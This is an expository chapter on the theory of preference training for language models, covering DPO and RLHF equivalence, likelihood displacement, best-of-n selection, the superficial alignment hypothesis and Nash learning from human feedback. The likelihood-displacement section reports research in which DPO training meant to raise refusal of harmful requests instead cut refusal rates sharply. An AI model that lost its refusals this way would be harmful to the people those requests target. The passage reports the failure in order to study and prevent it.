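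### When two stages and one stage agree

The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning aim at the same kind of optimum. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask when they would reach the same model from the same data. Their first theorem makes three assumptions:

- The available reward models are exactly the functions one gets by using a language model's log-probability for a whole response as its score.
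- Both stages find the true optimum.
- There is no starting model to stay close to. A bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many responses, replaces the KL penalty.

Under these assumptions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same language model as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. The best reward model and the best language model minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the reward model's scores are the log-probabilities of the directly fitted language model. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus then looks for the language model closest to the distribution proportional to exp(score). That distribution is the directly fitted model, so reinforcement learning returns that model.

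A second theorem restores the starting model and the KL penalty, and shows that the two-stage method gives the same result as DPO. It also assumes that the network can express the best fit among all possible language models. If it can't, the two methods may give different approximations.

The first assumption is partly realistic, because developers often build the reward model from a language model. But the reward model's new final layer scores the response as a whole instead of adding up one term per token. The assumption of exact optimisation is less realistic.

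Neither theorem requires many comparisons or good coverage of the possible responses. However, they equate only the sets of best solutions, so if the data leave many solutions equally good, the theorems do not determine which one a training run will find.

A third theorem concerns self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which turns demonstrations into preference pairs by treating the demonstrator's response as chosen and a response sampled from the model as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss, which weights every pair equally, the expected gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, even though the rejected responses seem to add information about the model's faults.

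The bread question shows why. If the demonstrator answers B, pushing B up moves the logits of A, B and C by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, as in imitation. SPIN also pushes down whatever the model samples. Before the sign is reversed, sampling A, B or C contributes +0.4, −0.6 or −0.6 to the push on A's logit. The model samples them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the average is 0.24 − 0.18 − 0.06 = 0. The averages for B and C are also zero, because the model's probabilities add up to one whatever its parameters are. On average, only the imitation step is left. This theorem holds whatever the network can express, but it requires samples from the current model. With the usual logistic loss, the weights differ between pairs, so the cancellation is not exact in general.

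### Sampling adds no human judgements

Swamy and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the form of the loss. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A reward model is a processed version of the judgements, so neither it nor the scores it gives to new samples can contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements do. The millions of scores in Ziegler and colleagues' training runs may have been useful, but they contained no human judgements beyond those used to fit the reward model.

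The argument applies only when the scores come from a fixed reward model. If people or a separately trained language model judge the new samples, their judgments add new information.

The equivalence also doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows only the rules will still learn a lot from practice games. Sampling and scoring responses could similarly help a language model work out consequences of the judgements that a direct fit would miss. Swamy and colleagues found that training on fresh samples beat direct fitting on summarisation, even with the same human data, so at least one assumption behind the equivalence fails in practice.

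### The distribution behind the judgements

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) suppose that each judge has an implicit probability distribution over responses. When shown two responses, the judge picks each with a chance proportional to its probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model with strengths that add up to one. Learning from comparisons then becomes density estimation, the statistical task of inferring a distribution, here the judge's, from data.

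For the bread question, the judges' distribution would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if a language model uses its own log-probabilities as scores, the best fit to the comparisons is the judges' distribution. In effect, the model imitates a hypothetical writer whose habits it infers from the judges' choices. The proof requires that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared, and it applies to the true preference probabilities, which a finite set of labels only approximates.

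DPO gives a different answer because it includes the starting model. At β = 1, its optimum multiplies each starting probability by the judges' probability and rescales the results, which again gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. But the judges may discount fluency and report only how far a response improves on what the starting model would usually write. In that case, these numbers are the judges' own distribution, and DPO has recovered it exactly. We cannot tell from the comparisons which reading of the labels is right, so calling preference training density estimation leaves open which density it estimates.

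The idea that judges choose by probability also works poorly when texts differ in length. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so long texts have very low probabilities even under a model that always writes at length. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated judge. It preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time, although it almost never wrote a short one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens largely removes this bias. The idea also assumes a single judge. When the researchers pooled simulated judgements from one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot, the fitted model produced lukewarm coffee.

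### A likelihood that constrains only ratios

Imitation training fits responses, so its loss falls only if the reference responses become more likely. DPO fits judgements about which response is better. Its loss depends on the ratio between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely.

The table shows three training results with the same DPO loss, for β = 0.1 and a pair of responses that both start with a log-probability of −20.

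| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | DPO loss | Change in chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −20 | 0.69 | |
| Chosen rises | −12 | −20 | 0.37 | 3,000 times more likely |
| Rejected falls | −20 | −28 | 0.37 | None |
| Both fall | −22 | −30 | 0.37 | 7.4 times less likely |

In the last row, m is 0.1 × (−2) − 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8, so the model predicts the judge's choice better than before. By the imitation objective, the same change makes the model worse, because the loss on the chosen response rises from 20 to 22. Since probabilities add up to one, the probability the two responses lost must have gone to responses in neither column of the dataset.

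The amounts here are tiny because each response started with a probability of about two in a billion, which is normal for a long text. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that makes one text less likely also affects many similar texts, which together can have a high total probability.

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but this does not rule out the problem, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper considers a weaker penalty that adds up only the terms for responses in the dataset and leaves the model free to do anything elsewhere. The same derivation turns this penalty into exactly the same DPO loss. With the weaker penalty, the optimal model gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its starting probability, as long as some response outside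 the dataset scores at least as high.

The figure of 37% is 1/e. If t is a response's new probability divided by its old one, its term in the KL divergence is proportional to t ln t, which is lowest at t = 1/e. The ratios cannot all fall below one when every response is included, so the full penalty is lowest when nothing changes, but they can when only two responses are included. Pipano and colleagues replace t ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the fall in probability and performed about as well as DPO.

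### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier researchers had blamed it on limited model capacity, or on the complications of training with many prompts and long responses. Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses, and the chosen token still lost probability. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

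A toy model shows how a preference between two negative answers can produce a positive one. Suppose the model represents each word by a single number for how negative it is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". It computes a number h from the prompt and multiplies it by each word's number to get the logits. At h = 0, the three words are equally likely. The logit of "No" minus the logit of "Never" is h − 2h = −h, so training on a preference for "No" over "Never" increases the gap by lowering h. At h = −1, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", as intended. But "No" now has a probability of 11%, "Never" 4% and "Yes" 84%. In DPO's terms, "Yes" has the highest implied score of the three, although no judge compared it with anything.

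Real models represent each token by a long list of numbers, and training changes those lists as well as the model's summary of the prompt. Razin and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in these models. The tokens that gain most are those whose lists align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' lists. If those two lists are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen answer.

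This can be harmless if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as the same word with a space in front of it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO step also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, with little effect on unrelated ones. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many of those cases.

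Razin and colleagues trained two models solely to refuse harmful requests more often, using pairs of each model's own responses and labelling refusals as better than compliance. Refusal rates on the training requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training then made one refusal more likely and a similar one less likely, much as with "No" and "Never", and probability shifted to compliant responses.

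To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the two responses. Their measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, adds up the representations across each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs grouped by score. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

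The simplest remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability by adding the imitation loss on that response to the DPO loss. This stopped the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Pairs that contrasted a refusal with compliance tended to score lower than pairs in which both responses refused or both complied, so filtering left the model with clearer comparisons.

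Other remedies change the training itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces how strongly training pushes down the rejected response, based on the current probabilities of both responses. It also describes DPO-Positive, which prevents the chosen response from becoming less likely, and a method that changes the starting model before preference training. None of these has solved the problem, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods that train directly on pairs.

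## View three: training only reweights what the model can already write

On the third view, preference training makes a model give its good answers more often but adds no new ones. Pretraining and imitation supply the abilities, and the comparisons select among them. The best theoretical argument starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score.

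### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a number for how well the evidence supports it, then rescales the results to add up to one. Korbak and colleagues therefore read the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. In the bread question, answer C starts one-sixth as likely as A. It scores 2 points more, so at β = 1 its exp(r/β) is 7.4 times as large, and it ends up 1.2 times as likely as A. Halving β squares the factor of 7.4, which is equivalent to applying the same evidence twice.

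"Evidence" is a loose word here, because the developers choose β and so decide how much the scores count. But the equivalence is exact. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof, which rearranges the training objective into

average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model) = β ln Z − β × KL(trained model, posterior)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the trained model, so raising the penalised score is the same as moving the model closer to the posterior. For the bread question at β = 1, ln Z is 0.77. The starting model has a penalised score of 0.50, and the difference of 0.27 is its KL divergence from the posterior.

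Korbak and colleagues also describe a case that uses no scores, only a rule that the model must never swear. The posterior reweights the model's texts by giving those with swear words a probability of zero and raising the probability of all others by the same factor. Developers can sample from it without any training by discarding each text that breaks the rule and drawing another.

### Zero stays zero

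If the starting model gives a response zero probability, so does the posterior, however high its score, and the KL penalty for producing that response is infinite.

Training can make rare responses more likely, but often not by much. Suppose the bread model has a fourth answer, D, which makes the same points as C in rhyming verse. It also scores 2, but the starting model gives it a probability of one in a million. At β = 1, its probability rises to 0.000001 × 7.39 / 2.15, or about 3.4 in a million. Lowering β barely helps. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the optimum preserves the relative probabilities of equally scored responses, so C stays 100,000 times as likely as D at any β.

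A rare answer that is better than C can gain much more probability. At β = 1, it would need to score 11.5 points more than C to become equally common, so judges would have to prefer it to C by 100,000 to one. But at β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their summariser, a lead of 0.58 points is enough, and judges need to prefer it only 64% of the time. When β is that small, the main obstacle is finding the rare answer.

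### The cost of finding a rare answer

A response with probability p appears about once in every 1/p samples. If that probability is one in a million, there is a 37% chance that the response won't appear in a million samples, and it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ziegler and colleagues drew two million samples in a training run, but these were spread across many different prompts.

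At the start of training, the average policy-gradient push is 0.15 for C and 0.0000015 for D. Even the average for D is misleading, because almost no batch contains D.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs that this cost can be unavoidable. The proofs use a starting model that almost never picks the better of two actions. Any method that learns from the model's samples, whether the data are fixed or fresh, then needs enough samples to include that action. This is a worst case, in which the model's other outputs provide no information about the better action.

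### Selecting the best of n samples

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters never change, so the starting model wrote everything the user sees.

Selection can still greatly change the mix of answers users see. With 16 samples of the bread question, the user sees A only if all 16 are A, which happens about three times in 10,000. The chance that none of the 16 is C is 0.9^16, or 19%, so the user sees C 81% of the time, compared with 10% for a single sample.

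The KL divergence between the selected responses and the starting model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The actual figure for the bread question is 1.6. Researchers had often treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so rare that n samples seldom contain a repeat, as with most long texts. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005.

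Beirami and colleagues also prove that the selected response beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the reward model. For example, among 17 independent samples without ties, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the first 16 beats the last one 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. They cite several studies in which best-of-n had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. If a method that cannot add anything to the model does this well, much of what preference training achieves could also come from selecting among responses the model can already write.

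But best-of-n can select a response only if the model samples it, so it raises any response's probability at most n-fold. At n = 16, D's probability could reach at most 16 in a million. The larger summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained ended up 14 nats from its starting model. Matching that by selection would take at least 3.3 million samples per post, whereas the trained model needs one. Training must have let it apply judgements on one post to another, which best-of-n cannot do.

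### How far the theorems reach

The formula for the optimum, the result about zeros and the bounds on best-of-n are theorems about probabilities, but it is an assumption that a real network ends up close to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice, compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why the average score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

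The theorems also take the model's starting probabilities as given. Concluding that training adds no abilities requires a further claim about real networks, that pretraining has already made the useful responses reasonably likely.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of that claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach those formats. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by imitation on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, with no preference training. They took 750 of the pairs from online forums and similar sources and wrote most of the rest themselves.

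On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's responses equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. This was impressive for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but the models differed in much more than their later training. A fair test of what preferences add would have started from the same pretrained model.

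Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that the result depended heavily on the measure used. They trained Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. The first model solved 14.7% of a test set and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the first model's answers 84% of the time, presumably because they read more like a chatbot's. When they varied the number of maths examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Because the models were trained by imitation, the experiments show that later training can change more than style, but not that training on comparisons does.

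By 2025, researchers were debating how much of the change is superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier successes with small datasets and clever prompts showed only that superficial methods work to some degree. It defines as superficial anything a model can gain from retraining its output layer alone, and finds that mathematical reasoning needs more than that.

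In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace the output layer with a more general measure, the length of the shortest program that makes a pretrained model reach a given score on a task. The length includes any examples, prompts or new weights in the program. On school maths problems, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly just added a good prompt.

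Human comparisons carry about as little information. Choosing the best of four summaries conveys at most two bits, so the 60,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected contain at most 15 kilobytes, not counting the texts themselves. That could hardly be enough to teach a model to write, but it could be enough to select among the ways of writing that a capable model has already learned.

This is good evidence that pretrained models need little information to perform much better, but it doesn't show that later training adds nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a best score of 58.4% from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, while the version its developers had trained further reached 82.8%. That further training included examples for the same maths test. The researchers can also only put upper limits on program length, since a shorter program may exist. The hypothesis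 has survived in a weaker form, which is that many tasks require little information.

### Reshaping and expansion

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey post-training methods and sort them by how they change a model's behaviour. A method expands what a model can do if it makes behaviour that was too rare to matter common enough to matter. It reshapes the model if it mainly moves probability among behaviours that were already common enough. They classify most preference training as reshaping. Fixed datasets usually contain responses that the model could already produce, though responses from a much stronger model can add something new. Online training relies on judgements of the model's own new responses, so good behaviour that the model rarely shows is still hard to find.

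This is an expert judgement about typical cases. Zhao and colleagues present their scheme as a way to compare methods, not as a measurement. The classification also depends on the threshold. If training raises a response's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the change counts as expansion with a threshold of one in 1,000 and as reshaping with a threshold of one in 100,000.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report related evidence in *The Invisible Leash*, from training on problems that a program can check. They found that, for a fixed number of samples, models lost correct solutions to more questions than they gained. The rewards came from checking answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences.

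### When "absent" means rare

The argument from zero probability hardly ever applies to a real language model. The model turns logits into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every string has some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum then gives every option some probability too. Exact zeros come from limits that developers impose, such as a maximum length.

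If models give every text a nonzero probability, "training only reweights" is true of every kind of training. For any two such models, a score equal to β times the logarithm of the second's probability divided by the first's turns the first into the second. This works even when the first model is a network with random weights, which nobody would say could already write, and the second is the same network after pretraining.

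The view therefore has to be about how far preference training moves the model. A random network might spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Suppose that training it to imitate text narrows this to 20 plausible tokens at each of 48 steps. That is a shift of 376 nats, compared with 14 nats for the summariser's preference training. By this measure, preference training looks like a small adjustment.

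But a small shift in a model's probabilities can add important knowledge. A model that has never seen a particular six-digit code may give each of the million possible codes the same probability, so it can already "write" the right one. Training it to give the right code every time shifts its distribution by only 13.8 nats, yet most people would say it had learned the code.

A response can also be rare even when each of its tokens is common. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about one in a million. If training raises each token's probability to 0.9, the text appears about one time in eight. A user who would almost never have seen that text now sees it regularly, and whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

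### Repeated rounds and shared weights

If developers train in several rounds, a response that becomes more common in one round is easier to sample in the next. Kim and colleagues prove that this can greatly speed up learning if each batch is large enough. Their proof assumes that judgements follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. The rounds help the model reach the optimum without changing it, because the KL penalty is still measured against the original starting model.

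Developers can also reset the starting model after each round, an option that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* considers. This does change the optimum. Suppose a fifth answer to the bread question, E, is C plus a way to save the dough. It scores 3 and has a starting probability of one in a million. At β = 1, each round makes E 2.7 times as likely relative to C, so E overtakes C in the twelfth round. Twelve rounds have the same optimum as one round at β = 1/12, so resetting the starting model amounts to weakening the penalty.

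Neither kind of repetition helps if E never appears. But the network may not need to sample E, because it uses the same weights for all its responses. Suppose judges of other cooking questions prefer answers that say how to save the dish. If the network represents this feature in the same way for a curdled sauce and for bread, training on the sauce makes E more likely too. The simplified model that Kim and colleagues study includes this effect. In that model, the sampled responses need to vary in the features that matter, but they don't need to include the best response. The data can therefore look far better when judged by the variation in those features than by the rarity of the best response.

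It is a conjecture that real networks have features that transfer this neatly. The summariser's shift of 14 nats suggests that something does transfer, but the model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" began to answer "Yes", so the wrong thing can transfer. If the right feature does transfer, E's probability depends on the penalty strength β. At β = 1, it rises only to about nine in a million. At β = 0.05, the optimum makes E nearly 5,000 times as likely as C, so the model would usually give an answer that no judge had read.

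## View four: comparisons do not define a single thing to maximise

The first three views assume that every response has a score. On the fourth view, a set of comparisons need not define one. People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and those who disagree may care about the outcome to very different degrees. Developers can still pick something to maximise, but the comparisons don't determine what it should be.

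### Three toasts in a circle

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and the model can write three. A is funny, B is sentimental and C is short. A third of the judges rank them A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every judge is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), Ramon Llull noticed this cycle in the thirteenth century while writing about church elections, and Condorcet later formalised it.

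No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If judges compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69 per comparison, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicted the majorities correctly, so a developer watching the loss would see little sign of the problem.

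The fitted scores also depend on how often judges compare each pair. If eight in ten comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs split the rest evenly, A scores 0.56 above B and 0.28 above C, even though most judges prefer C to A.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent preference cycles, and with enough data its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appeared.

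### Win rate as the goal

A preference model gives no single response a score, but it does allow one language model to be better than another. Sample a response from each, and average the probability that the first beats the second:

win rate of p against q = average of P(y beats y′) over y sampled from p and y′ sampled from q

Munos and colleagues look for a model whose win rate is at least 50% against every other model. In game theory, such a model is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a language model and try to beat the other's.

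For the toasts, the answer is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a rival that always gives A, this mixture has a win rate of (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3, or 50%. Its win rate is also 50% against B and C, and so against any mixture of the three. Every other strategy loses to some rival more than half the time. For example, a model that always gives A loses to C two times in three, and one that splits its answers evenly between A and B loses to A 58% of the time.

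When one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that response. So if the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the model is free to choose any response to each prompt, maximising the score and maximising the win rate favour the same response. Munos and colleagues point out that the two goals can conflict when the choice is restricted, even if the formula is exactly right. Suppose one model's responses always score 1, and another's score 10 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second model has the higher average score, 3, but wins only 49% of the time because a win counts the same however large the lead.

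The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in who the judges are. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the judges, A gets a slightly higher score than the other toasts. Without a KL penalty, a model trained on the scores would then always give A, although 66% of judges prefer C. The equilibrium barely moves, to 34%, 32% and 34%. (A penalty softens the contrast. With β at 0.05 and three equally likely toasts to start from, training on the scores raises A only to 43%.)

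Munos and colleagues think a near-even mixture suits a diverse population better. It does in one respect, because no group always gets its least favourite toast. But a user who asks once has about a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite under either policy.

### How self-play looks for the mixture

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single model can find an equilibrium by training against itself. This avoids training two models against each other, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. One model is enough because both players in this game have the same options and the same goal, so if they start out identical and learn by the same rule, they stay identical. In practice, the model writes several responses, a judge or preference model compares them, and each response's reward is the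 proportion of the others that it beats. The role-play method of Cao and colleagues works in a similar way.

Suppose the toast model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for C. Against the model's own output, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%, so training makes C more common and B less common. Once C is common, B starts to win because it beats C, and as B spreads, A benefits. The model can keep cycling like this without settling.

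Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the average of all the versions of the model produced during training. Using that average directly would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove that the latest version itself approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. After T steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1) nats, so it is loose for the first several thousand steps. The proof also treats the model as a table of probabilities, one per response. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends convergence results to more realistic models and suggests that plain self-play may be unstable.

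Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on three options and three groups of judges. Each group's preferences were consistent, but they formed a cycle when pooled. Self-play found the right mixture almost exactly, while training on a reward model usually ended with a single option. Their other tests used simulated robots. When they flipped some of the judgements at random, the reward model did noticeably better on some tasks, presumably because fitting one model to many judgements averages out mistakes.

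Munos and colleagues trained language models on the Reddit summarisation task, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a conventional RLHF model 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat that same model 49% of the time. The researchers say these results don't show that either approach is better, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality. The results also don't show whether preferences among summaries contain cycles for the method to exploit.

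### When the larger group cares less

Cycles need at least three responses, but comparisons can mislead with only two. Suppose six people in ten prefer A, and each get 1 unit more benefit from it than from B. The other four prefer B, and each get 4 units more from it than from A. If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and a reward model scores it 0.41 higher. But compared with giving everyone B, giving everyone A benefits the first six by 6 units in total and leaves the other four worse off by 16. Maximising win rate instead doesn't help, because the equilibrium is also to give A every time.

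The comparisons would be more informative if people made mistakes. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own benefits as the scores. Those who gain 1 unit from A pick it 73% of the time, and those who gain 4 from B pick B 98% of the time. B now wins 55% of comparisons. People who gain more choose more consistently, but this effect is limited because nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time. If seven people prefer A and three prefer B, A wins 52% of comparisons, although B still produces more total benefit (12 units against 7).

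Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average benefit from the model the method produces, in the worst case. They make these assumptions:

- Each user's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1.
- Each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores equal to k times their own benefits. At k = 10, a user who gets 0.1 more from one response picks it 73% of the time.
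- There is one prompt, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

If each user contributes a single comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

At k = 10 this is 5, so even the best method could give users only a fifth of the benefit they might have had.

The proof relies on a small group with strong preferences. Suppose k = 10 and there are 21 users. One user gets a benefit of 1 from a special response and nothing from any other. The other 20 each get 0.01 from every ordinary response and nothing from the special one. The first user nearly always picks the special response, and each of the others picks it 47.5% of the time, so overall it wins 50% of its comparisons. Ordinary responses also tie with one another. The data therefore doesn't distinguish the special response from the ordinary ones, even though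 its average benefit is 0.048 and theirs is 0.0095.

The table shows how distortion grows when k is large. A KL limit caps how far the trained model may move from the starting model.

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | k/2 | k/2 |
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between k and k²/4 | Exponential in k, or unlimited |

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the model can give. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks the other two responses, which are the ones the language model has to choose between. The "unlimited" result applies when the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how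 well RLHF does under a KL limit when the compared responses come from the starting model, so the worst figures may not apply to developers who collect their data that way.

These are worst cases, and the researchers did not estimate the loss for any real population. The result that covers all methods also weakens if each user makes two or more comparisons, because a method could then look for patterns within one person's answers. The whole framework assumes that one person's benefit can be added to another's. Someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to regret the lost total, but also no obvious reason to prefer the majority's choice.

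### Asking how much better

Strength of preference matters even when only one person's opinion counts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) considers a single developer choosing between two models. One fixes a dangerous error in a medical answer, and the other improves the wording of answers to two other prompts. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. If the medical fix is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better, but the labels record only which answer won on each prompt, not by how much.

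Their theorem generalises this. Two developers who agree on the better response to every prompt, but disagree about which prompts matter more, would produce identical comparison data. Any training method would therefore give both the same model, and when the choice is between certain pairs of candidate models, that model must be the wrong one for one of the developers. The theorem only applies when improving one answer means sacrificing another, because both developers would want a model that gave the best response to every prompt. Training seems to involve such sacrifices. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum found that 27% of the validation examples they tracked had a higher loss than at the start.

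A large Bradley–Terry gap doesn't measure how much the difference between two texts matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The better text wins almost every comparison in both cases, so the gaps are similar.

The researchers instead asked labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to swap the worse response for the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. Training uses a modified DPO loss, (m − w)², where m is DPO's implied score gap and w is the stated amount. This loss trains the model to match the size of each preference as well as its direction.

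In a small test, labellers could judge two whole models because the models differed on only three prompts. The new method favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. The difference was smaller with full training on real data, where both methods favoured the better response in about 51% of held-out pairs, barely more than chance. When the researchers weighted pairs by how much labellers would pay, the new method reached 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on matters of style. These results suggest that stated amounts direct training towards what people care about, but neither model had learned much about their preferences.

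### Are comparisons better measurements than ratings?

Asking labellers for amounts means reconsidering early RLHF researchers' choice of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues abandoned scores from 1 to 10 partly because they found it hard to gauge how well labellers were doing, although they accepted that a score could carry more information than a comparison.

Comparisons are noisy too. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% (±2) of pairs, and that the researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4), so a labeller predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. Agreement between researchers fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same preference-trained model, and rose to about 80% when one was a human reference. Agreement was lower still when people chose among more options. Ziegler and colleagues found that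 an author and a labeller picked the same Reddit summary out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

These figures don't show whether people disagree or just make mistakes. If each researcher independently picked the better summary 84% of the time, any two would agree 73% of the time, even if their tastes were identical. There is some evidence of mistakes. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, though discussion can also lead people to defer to one another. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as it would if some errors were random.

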